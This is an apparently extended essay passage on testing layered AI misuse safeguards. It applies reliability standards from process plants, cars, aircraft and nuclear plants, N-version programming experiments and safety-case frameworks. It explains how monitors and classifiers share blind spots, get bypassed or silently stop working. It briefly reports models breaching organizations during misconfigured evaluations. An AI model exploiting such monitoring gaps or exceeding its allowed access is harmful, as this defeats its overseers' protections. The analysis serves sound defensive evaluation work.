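Leaving out common causes can also make a system appear more reliable than it is. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies record one shutdown function, with two sensors, two valves and a shared logic unit, as two separate functions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor and valve fails 1 time in 100, the logic unit fails 1 time in 1,000, and beta is 10% for each pair. The sensors fail together with probability 0.00108, and so do the valves. Adding the logic unit's 0.001 gives about 0.0032, or 1 failure in 320 demands. An analyst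 who records two independent functions gives each a failure probability of 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.021 and squares it to get 0.00044, or 1 in 2,300, which makes the same equipment appear about seven times as reliable.

### Cars

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The level determines how rigorously engineers have to test, analyze and document a part. QM, which ranks below A, means ordinary quality management.

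Under a method called ASIL decomposition, engineers may replace one requirement with two redundant ones and develop each at a lower level. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) sets out the permitted pairs, and the 2018 edition keeps them:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A; B and B; D and QM |
| C | B and A; C and QM |
| B | A and A; B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

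If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels in each pair add up to the original level. Engineers may also split a requirement more than once. For example, they can split a D requirement into C and A, then split the C into B and A.

In the pairs with QM, one element keeps the full requirement. *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, an engineer's blog post (sakurai, 2018), gives the example of a controller that must never switch on a certain function while the car is moving. A simple circuit that cuts the signal whenever the car moves can carry the full D requirement. The controller's software then needs only ordinary quality management, so the manufacturer can reuse conventional software and avoid expensive safety development. This makes sense because the circuit is much easier to check than the software.

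ISO allows the reduction only if each of the two elements satisfies the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. If they aren't sufficiently independent, both keep the original level. Duplicate devices or copies of the same software generally don't qualify. The reduction generally doesn't extend to a part that selects or switches between channels, since a mistake there can defeat both.

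Engineers check independence with a dependent-failure analysis. They look for common causes, which can make both elements fail, and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other's. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) added guidance on this analysis and a framework for finding dependencies such as shared resources, shared input data and parts of identical type. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) discusses applying this analysis to the whole chain from cameras and radar to the algorithms that interpret their data.

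Decomposition doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures, so even a QM controller has to meet those of the original level. Integration also stays at the original level under clause 5.4.12 of the 2018 edition, which a reader cites in the discussion under sakurai's post. For an original level of D, a manufacturer may develop and test two parts at level B, but has to integrate them and test the combination at level D.

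According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for software error handling at level D. A manufacturer might therefore need a second channel even without seeking a lower requirement for a component.

The basis for the pairs is less clear. An ASIL for software describes the rigor of development, not a measured failure rate, so nobody can multiply failure rates to confirm that two B components together meet D. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, published in 2009, two years before ISO 26262, criticized existing standards for presenting such credit "without any justification". In *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), engineers who had helped develop ISO 26262 reported that companies were applying the method inconsistently. They stressed that it concerns systematic failures, and that companies cannot use it to relax the requirements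 for random hardware failures.

### Aircraft

Aircraft makers follow ARP4754, a guidance document that the engineering society SAE International revised in 2010 (revision A) and 2023 (revision B). It grades development work from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety.

For each accident, engineers list the minimal cut sets, which ARP4754 calls functional failure sets. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophic outcome, the function that fails gets level A. If it takes several independent failures, engineers can develop either one member of the set at level A or two at level B. Any other members must reach at least level C, or higher if their own failure would be serious enough. A fourth or fifth member doesn't lower these minimum levels.

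Moving from level A to level B removes only two of the 71 objectives in DO-178C, the corresponding guidance for aviation software. At level B, developers still have to test both outcomes of every decision in the program, but they no longer have to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The bigger reduction is in independent checking, since someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of the objectives at level A and 18 at level B.

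Under ARP4754, whether a level can be lowered also depends on what exactly is independent. If two computers run different software, written by different teams to the same written requirements, the software can drop to level B. Work on the requirements stays at level A, because a mistake in them would affect both computers. Engineers must also substantiate the claim of independence with the rigor of the original level.

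### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators are especially cautious about software. A reactor's protection system often has four redundant channels, but if all four run the same program, one bug can disable them all. IEC 61226, an international standard for nuclear control systems, suggests that an operator claim no better than about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a single system that contains software, even software of the highest quality. The limit covers common failures of the system's redundant channels, so adding channels does not let the operator claim a lower failure rate.

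Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies a similar limit to common-cause failure in general. Under its assessment principles, the best supportable claim for a simple system is about 1 failure in 100,000 demands, and for a complex or novel system it may be only 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. An operator who needs a lower failure rate has to add a different kind of system. Sizewell B, a British power station, backs up its computerized protection system with a second one that doesn't use computers.

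Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required applicants to consider a common-cause failure of the digital protection system and show that the plant could cope with it, typically through diverse equipment. In 2023 it began to accept risk-based arguments as an alternative. Its staff guidance has also exempted devices simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. No classifier that reads free text could meet that condition, because there are far too many possible prompts to test.

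### What carries over to AI

None of these standards covers the safeguards on a chatbot, but standards bodies have begun to write about machines that contain learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses redundancy, ensembles of different models and supervision by a simpler conventional function as ways to contain an AI component's errors. It is guidance and assigns no fixed credit for any of these. A follow-up meant to add requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has been in preparation. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262. Neither 2024 document includes a table of permitted pairs for learned components.

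Researchers who have tried to apply the older rules to machine learning disagree on how far redundancy can lower a component's requirement. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends three or more redundant components with different models, training data and development teams. It identifies no way to lower their required level except ISO 26262 decomposition, and concludes that each component may still need safeguards against design faults at the original level. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), which considers transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, is more optimistic. It cites earlier work in which a vehicle checks the independence and diversity of its subsystems while running.

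ISO 26262 also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. This matters for AI because a classifier can miss a disguised prompt without any malfunction, simply because it never learned to recognize the disguise. The 2019 paper on automated driving therefore proposes extending dependent-failure analysis to such shortcomings, so that engineers would check two perception systems for shared blind spots as well as a shared power supply.

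This is the main reason figures for random hardware failures don't carry over to safeguards. If two valves of the same model each fail 1 time in 100 through wear, they will mostly fail at different times. But two copies of a classifier that misses 1 prompt in 100 will miss the same prompts, so their joint miss rate is still 1 in 100. Different classifiers should do better, but how much better has to be measured. In experiments, separately written programs have also failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

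Repeated testing also works differently. A hidden hardware fault lasts until the next test, so if faults arise at a rate λ and the plant tests the part at intervals of T, the part is out of action for a fraction of about λT/2 of the time. Reeve's sample data sheet for a position sensor lists 2.1 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. With a yearly test, that gives:

2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0092

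The sheet lists 0.0094. Testing the sensor every six months would roughly halve that figure, but running the same prompts through an unchanged classifier twice as often would not change its miss rate. To lower that rate, a developer has to find new kinds of prompt that the classifier misses and then retrain it.

The standards' conditions for lowering a component's requirement apply to AI safeguards better than their numbers do. ISO 26262 requires each redundant element to satisfy the original requirement by itself, which is possible for layers that can each veto a request but not for the stages of a cascade. In GPT-5.6's cascade, neither the topic classifier nor the reasoner can block a harmful request without the other, so the presence of one could not justify a lower requirement for the other. The topic classifier also resembles the switching parts that ISO 26262 generally excludes from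 any reduction, because it routes conversations.

The aviation rule about shared requirements also applies to written policies. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful biology requests and build a separate output classifier, but use one document to define those requests for both. If that document overlooks a dangerous technique, both layers may let it through, even if their networks are very different. By ARP4754's logic, the developer could relax the testing of the two layers but would have to check the document as thoroughly as if there were only one layer.

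Refusal training is roughly comparable to a plant's ordinary control system, because the model that refuses is also the system doing the work. OpenAI measured miss rates for refusal training alone of 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% for GPT-6 Sol, which correspond to risk reduction factors of about 18 and 500. A regulator who applied the process industry's cap on the ordinary control system would credit each with a factor of 10 at most. That may be too strict for GPT-6 Sol, but the plant engineers in the LOPA example were held to the same limit despite a spotless operating record.

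An AI agent that starts doing something harmful without a user's request is closer to the failed steam control loop. The model's own behavior is the cause, so under the LOPA rule its refusal training would get no credit as a layer. The monitors and filters around the model would have to provide the risk reduction otherwise credited to that training.

The closed block valves also have an equivalent in AI safeguards. Even a classifier with a very low miss rate gives no protection where an engineer has switched it off for a product, or where requests reach the model by a route that bypasses it. Under Bridges and colleagues' rule, the miss rate a developer claims for a classifier must include those lapses. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful prompts but is inactive for another 3% of traffic, its effective miss rate is about 4%, and only a check of the deployed system would reveal it.

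## The view that each layer must be tested as if it stood alone

Under the older safety standards, engineers get credit for combining layers only after they show that the layers are independent. Developers of AI safeguards have no established way to show this, and one response is to give them no such credit. On this view, a developer that wants its stack to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful cases must test every layer against that target and may not multiply the layers' miss rates to reach it.

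### What remains true without independence

Suppose a developer knows the miss rates of two layers, p₁ and p₂, but nothing about how their misses overlap. The joint miss rate can't be higher than either of them, because any case that both layers miss is a case that each layer misses. And if the two rates add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable. These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

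max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two layers each miss 1% of cases, their joint miss rate is between 0 and 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, which is in that range, but the separate test results don't support it over any other value. Adding a layer lowers the upper limit only if it has a lower miss rate than every existing layer. Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a stack reaches that limit when every case missed by the layer with the lowest miss rate also gets past all the others.

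Assuming that failures are independent can greatly change the estimated risk. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three versions of a control program that run once a second and vote on each result. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote goes wrong in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be from 0 to about 1 in 100.

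The upper bound supports a weaker rule than testing every layer in full. If one layer in a veto arrangement has been shown to miss fewer than 1 case in 10,000, the stack does too, however poor the other layers are. The developer can also split the tests between two layers. If the stack misses more than 1 case in 10,000, every layer must too, and the chance that two such layers both pass 14,978 separately drawn tests is below 5%. That takes 29,956 tests in total, the same as testing one layer alone, while testing five layers in full would take about 150,000.

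The usual reason to test every layer is that the developer doesn't know which layer a given attack will face. A single well-tested input classifier is enough only if it is switched on and reads everything that reaches the model. The layer that did best in testing may do almost nothing against a hostile instruction hidden in a retrieved document.

The view's arithmetic also leaves out the harmless requests that a strict layer refuses. The invented classifier from earlier gives harmless requests an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3. To miss only 1 harmful request in 10,000, it needs a threshold of about −0.72, which makes it refuse 76% of harmless requests. A developer with classifiers of that quality can't meet the standard with a usable product. The developer can either build better classifiers or claim no more for the stack than testing has shown for its best layer.

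Unknown dependence between layers matters much less in a cascade. If testers measure each layer of the earlier cascade on all harmful cases and find catch rates of 95% and 90%, the combined catch rate is at least 85%, compared with 85.5% if the layers were independent.

### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

The upper bound is a worst case, and a developer might reply that separate teams would hardly ever build layers that overlap so badly. Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the computer takes a majority vote. Some of them also concluded that each version would need less testing. In 1984 the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, suggested that combining versions that hadn't gone through verification and validation might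 cut costs while making the result more reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams aren't enough. Their argument carries over directly to safeguards. Imagine all the layers that competent teams might build to the same specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss input x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers mostly speak of the difficulty of an input. Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from this population. On any one input neither layer affects the other, so the chance that both miss it is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the joint miss rate:

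joint miss rate = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so:

joint miss rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate of a single layer, so the first term is the familiar product. The second term is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

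Suppose 10% of inputs are difficult, and each layer misses 1 in 10 of those and no others. Each layer's miss rate is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Two layers both miss 1 in 100 difficult inputs, so their joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. That is ten times the 0.01% given by multiplying their individual miss rates, even though the teams that built them never communicated.

The result depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is:

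| Share of inputs that are difficult | Chance that a layer misses a difficult input | Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate, two layers | Joint miss rate, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who tests the layers one at a time measures a 1% miss rate in every row, so more testing of that kind would not distinguish the rows. The product rule's error also grows with the number of layers. When 10% of inputs are difficult, the rule is off by a factor of 10 for two layers and 100 for three. In the last row, adding layers makes no difference because every team's layer would miss the remaining cases.

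Eckhardt and Lee had no data on input difficulty, so they made up a distribution they thought was reasonable. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independent failures would give a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below 1 in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the 5 needed if failures were independent.

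In their model, adding programs can also make a system worse. If 60% of all programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to vote for the wrong answer. Safeguards in a veto arrangement don't have this problem, because any one layer can block the request.

The model has two limits that matter for AI safeguards. First, it gives an average over random pairs of layers, so a particular pair may do much better, and its two layers may even fail on entirely separate inputs. Second, it assumes that all the layers come from one population. This assumption fits two text classifiers from the same team fairly well, but is a poor fit for refusal training paired with a check on account history.

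### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption statistically. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

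The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

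Some pairs failed together as often as the Fréchet bound allows. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and a particular Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. Another Virginia program failed on 71 cases, and the same two Irvine programs failed each time, so neither would have stopped any of those failures in a veto arrangement.

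Redundancy looks better on average. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. Adding a second program in a veto arrangement would therefore have cut failures by a factor of more than 50 on average. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.4 in a million, so assuming independence is roughly 36 times too optimistic. A supporter of credit can fairly say that a factor of 50 is worth having. But a developer deploys one particular pair, and the pairs in this experiment ranged from no shared failures to complete overlap.

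About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the comparison has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

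Avizienis and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process rather than proper N-version programming, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow different designs. They also said their own experiments at UCLA had found hardly any identical faults.

Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Counting identical faults can miss joint failures, because Knight and Leveson had found programs failing together through faults that looked unrelated. They also pointed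 out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which gave its programmers less freedom to write different programs.

The critics' best support is a later NASA experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had 20 programs written at four universities. By Knight and Leveson's account, this experiment also found that failures weren't independent. But redundancy still helped a good deal, since single programs failed about 1 time in 170 and groups of three about 1 time in 5,000.

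Part of the criticism is still valid. Both experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other applications. They claimed only that reliability estimates assuming independence could be far too optimistic, not that redundancy was useless. The debate has become practical again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same one.

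### Designs that differ on purpose

If two teams find the same inputs difficult because they work in the same way, a developer can make them work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that come from different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

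joint miss rate = E[θ_A × θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair then does better than independent layers would.

In the earlier example, each method finds 10% of inputs difficult and misses 1 in 10 of those. Their joint miss rate depends heavily on how many difficult inputs they share. If they find the same inputs difficult, it is 0.1%. If only a tenth of A's difficult inputs are also difficult for B, it is 0.01%, exactly the product of their individual miss rates. If they share none, it is zero.

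Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Identical parts can fail together because some operating conditions are hard on all of them, but the same conditions may not be hard on parts deliberately designed to be different.

This is the strongest reply to the standalone view, because a good stack does combine very different mechanisms. It shows that large credit is possible in principle, but not how much credit a given pair of layers deserves, since that depends on a covariance that nobody can determine from a design document. A probe and a text classifier may have learned what counts as harmful from the same examples, so the same unusual request could be difficult for both even though they work very differently. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to distribute different methods among the versions of a system when one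 correct version is enough, as in a veto arrangement. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule except under conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

Testing can make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. Suppose a tenth of inputs are difficult, and each layer misses 1 in 10 of those, plus an extra 1% of all inputs because of its own random quirks. Each layer then misses 2% of inputs, and two such layers together miss 0.13%. If the developer tests each layer thoroughly and removes all the quirks, each layer's miss rate falls to 1%, but the joint miss rate falls only to 0.1%, far short of the fourfold improvement the product rule would imply.

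The quirks were mostly faults that the other layer already covered. Knight and Leveson suspected a similar pattern in their own data, where the faults that survived debugging were often the shared ones. They later cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures, and suggested that people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs. This is a problem for the standalone view, because deeper tests of each layer are worth less than they appear unless testers look specifically for cases that other layers also miss.

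### What it costs to prove independence

A developer could try to earn the credit by showing that the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 1% of cases, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises their joint miss rate from 0.01% to about 0.3%. That increase is easy to detect, because about 1,000 cases run through both layers would almost certainly include at least one joint miss. But confirming that the joint rate is as low as 0.01% takes about 30,000 joint tests without a joint miss. Testing the stack directly takes just as many, so a developer that has run these tests no longer needs the product rule.

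Testing layer B only on the cases that layer A misses still requires running many cases through A. If A misses 1% of cases and B misses at most 1% of those, the stack misses at most 0.01%. To show this, a developer needs 299 cases that A misses and B catches, and finding them means running about 29,900 cases through A. A looser claim takes proportionally fewer cases. If B catches all 29 of 29 cases that A misses, which take about 2,900 cases to find, the developer can claim that B misses at most 10% of A's misses and that the stack therefore misses at most 0.1%.

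Red teamers, who attack a system on the developer's behalf, can find A's misses much faster than random sampling can. Red teaming is probably the best way for a developer to get evidence about how much A's and B's misses overlap. But red teamers find the misses they know how to look for, so B may perform differently on the others.

A clean test record is no help with the question of overlap, because only misses can show whether two layers miss the same cases.

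Butler and Finelli showed how this can mislead. Suppose a single version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A team that runs the system for a year will most likely see no joint failure, just as it would if the versions were independent. If the team takes this as proof of independence, it will calculate a failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, when the true rate is 1 in 100,000, more than 300 times as high.

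Engineers accept without testing that physically well-separated hardware fails independently. Butler and Finelli argued that this assumption can't be extended to programming errors, because they come from human reasoning and no law of physics makes one person's mistakes independent of another's. The same objection applies to classifiers that learn from human-written examples.

Butler and Finelli were mainly concerned with software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. A common requirement for such software is a failure chance of 1 in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, a team would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Correcting faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six programs in an earlier experiment and estimated that meeting the requirement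 this way would take 19 to 66 years of testing, even with tests running a thousand times faster than real operation.

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A long record without failures says surprisingly little about a much longer future. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a layer's miss rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next n will also be clean is:

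(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

After n clean tests, the probability that the next n will also be clean is just over one half for any large n. An assessor who has seen 368 clean tests should therefore put the chance of another 368 clean ones at about 50%. Higher confidence or a longer forecast requires another kind of evidence.

How far these limits apply to AI safeguards depends on the target. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is far less demanding than 1 in a billion, and Butler and Finelli accepted that experiments can show whether failures are independent in less demanding systems. Where a program can write and grade the test cases, 30,000 joint tests are feasible, and the case for the standalone view is much weaker. The case remains strong where an expert has to build each test by hand, because few developers could pay for 30,000 such tests, either to measure the stack or to justify multiplying the layers'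 miss rates.

*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), takes a position between the two camps. It finds clear evidence that diverse versions make a system more reliable, but no agreement on how much, and it finds the gain very hard to estimate for any particular system. It also describes how a regulator handled a demanding target for the computerized protection system at Sizewell B, which was meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. A later study showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would still leave the plant's risk tolerable, and the regulator accepted that figure. An AI developer could similarly work out how low the joint miss rate has to be before arguing about credit.

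### A layer simple enough to be perfect

In one kind of stack, probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that the layers fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a system that pairs a complex channel A, which certainly has faults, with a channel B so simple and thoroughly analyzed that it may have none. The system is safe if either channel works.

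If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The system can then fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, state the resulting limit:

chance of system failure ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is not perfect)

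The multiplication is valid here, even though difficult inputs invalidate the ordinary product rule, because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one input to the next. A difficult input makes A more likely to fail and might make an imperfect B more likely to fail too, but it can't create a fault in a B that has none.

Suppose an AI agent's monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100. A permission check behind it is meant to refuse every command to delete a production database, and engineers put the chance of any fault in that check at 1 in 20. The chance that a harmful deletion command gets through is then at most 1 in 2,000. The developer has tested the monitor only to the 1 in 100 level, but was able to analyze the permission check very carefully because it is a few lines of code.

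The 1 in 2,000, though, averages over the engineers' uncertainty about whether the check is perfect or faulty, so it isn't a miss rate in the usual sense. If the check is perfect, no such command gets through, and if it is faulty, as many as 1 in 100 may. The 1 in 20 is a judgment about the quality of an analysis, so a test run can't confirm it the way it can confirm a miss rate.

Most AI safeguards could not serve as channel B. Refusal training and classifiers that read free text are too complex to be plausibly perfect. Access controls, network isolation and fixed limits on what an agent may do come much closer, but they stop only what their rules describe. A permission check on database deletion, for example, does not stop an agent from filling the database with false records. Littlewood and Rushby's argument therefore justifies lighter testing of a complex layer for some kinds of harm,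 in particular those a developer can define precisely enough to forbid outright.

### Layers that fail without anyone noticing

A developer that has measured overlap correctly can still be wrong about the stack a month later. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a fallacy of defence in depth. When several protections overlap, the failure of one has no visible effect, so nobody repairs it. When people are under pressure to save time and money, these failures accumulate until the system depends on one working protection, while everyone involved believes there are several.

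Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests a month to a stack with two independent layers that each miss 1%. About one request gets through every ten months. If the second layer stops working, ten get through every month, and no alert goes out because the second layer would have sent it.

Yang found a mild version of this while measuring language models that judge an agent's actions. He requested one model for a judge, but the service supplied an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the field that records which model answered. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations whose expected isolation was misconfigured.

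Testing each layer separately catches this sort of failure quickly. A layer that has stopped working misses the first harmful prompt it receives, so a few known prompts a day are enough to show that each layer is running. This is a good reason to test every layer often, but it doesn't require testing any of them to 1 in 10,000. Partial decline is harder to detect. If a layer's miss rate has risen from 1% to 5%, a run of 59 harmful prompts will expose at least one miss 95% of the time, but a healthy layer would also miss at least one 45% of the time.

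People may also take less care when they know that a backup exists. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security for three reasons. Extra protections can introduce new shared causes of failure, and each additional guard might be working for the other side. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to step in. Managers who feel well protected may take risks that they would otherwise avoid.

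The chance that a force of guards includes a traitor can be surprisingly large. Suppose, for illustration, that each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one. A force of 10 then has about a 1% chance of including at least one traitor, and a force of 100 has about a 9.5% chance. Software layers don't pose this risk, but every human reviewer who can read flagged conversations or approve exceptions adds to it.

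Shirking is the closest parallel to reduced testing. A team that tests its layer less because another team's layer stands behind it is doing deliberately what Sagan feared guards would do by habit. Whether this makes the stack worse than a single layer depends on how many more cases each layer misses as a result. Suppose a single layer, built and tested with full care, would miss 1% of cases. Two independent layers would together miss 1% if each missed 10%. But if all the misses fall among the difficult tenth of inputs, as in the earlier example, the pair would miss 1% if each layer missed only about 3.2%.

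## The view that the assembled stack is what must be tested

On the first two views, developers estimate what gets past a stack from tests of its parts. On the third, they should measure this directly, with an end-to-end test as the main evidence, because harm depends only on what gets past all the layers together. Yang's title, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, is a fair summary of this view. Tests of single layers still help developers find out why something got through and whether a repair worked.

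The main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know how the layers' misses overlap, since an end-to-end test counts shared misses whatever their cause. It also works for designs in which the layers' separate miss rates don't determine the combined rate, such as the system that averages a probe's score with a classifier's. The disadvantage is that it requires many tests. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000, and the developer can't reduce that number by testing the layers separately and multiplying their miss rates.

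### Safety cases

An end-to-end test shows how one version of a stack held up against one set of attacks. To conclude that a product is safe enough to release, a developer also needs a written argument, which safety engineers call a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three elements: claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which are the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers break the top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

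*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm. In a control case, the only kind that depends on the stack, the developer accepts that the model has the skill but argues that safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for building the second kind:

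1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out altogether and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, with third parties either collecting it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

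The institute's third step allows red teaming of "either all safeguards combined or individual components". End-to-end evidence is therefore optional, and a developer has to decide which kind of evidence each claim needs.

### A worked example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them from the UK institute, show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a hypothetical developer might follow these steps. The developer's stack has refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and daily retraining against new ones.

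The developer begins with a threat model in which attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route. Experts write a set of requests that these attackers would need answered.

A red team then tries to get those requests answered, and the developer records how many answers each tester obtains for the time spent. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. To favor the testers, the developer lets them choose the easiest requests first and use any resource a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks for sale. They earn money for succeeding and hold no shares in the company.

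Account bans get a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time attacking the other layers. In the main test, instead of banning testers, the system tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing everything at once is often impractical, so developers may have to combine separate results.

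This approach partly returns to testing layers separately, but it avoids the product rule. The main test measures how often the other layers would trigger a ban, and the second test measures only how much each ban hinders an attacker. The developer still has to assume that a ban hinders every attack equally.

The next step turns effort into risk. Let r be the number of requests an attacker has had answered, Q the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra days they need to evade the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success depends on r, so safeguards only delay it:

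p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards. If attackers make a attempts a year, a success does damage D, and f(t) is the distribution of how long they persist, then the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year (all numbers here are invented). An attacker needs 60 answers, and anyone who gets them all has a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting them takes 30 days at two requests a day, and 50% of attackers persist that long. Safeguards add one day per request, which raises the total to 90 days, and 10% persist. Without any AI assistant, the work takes 180 days, and 2% persist.

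| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.25 |
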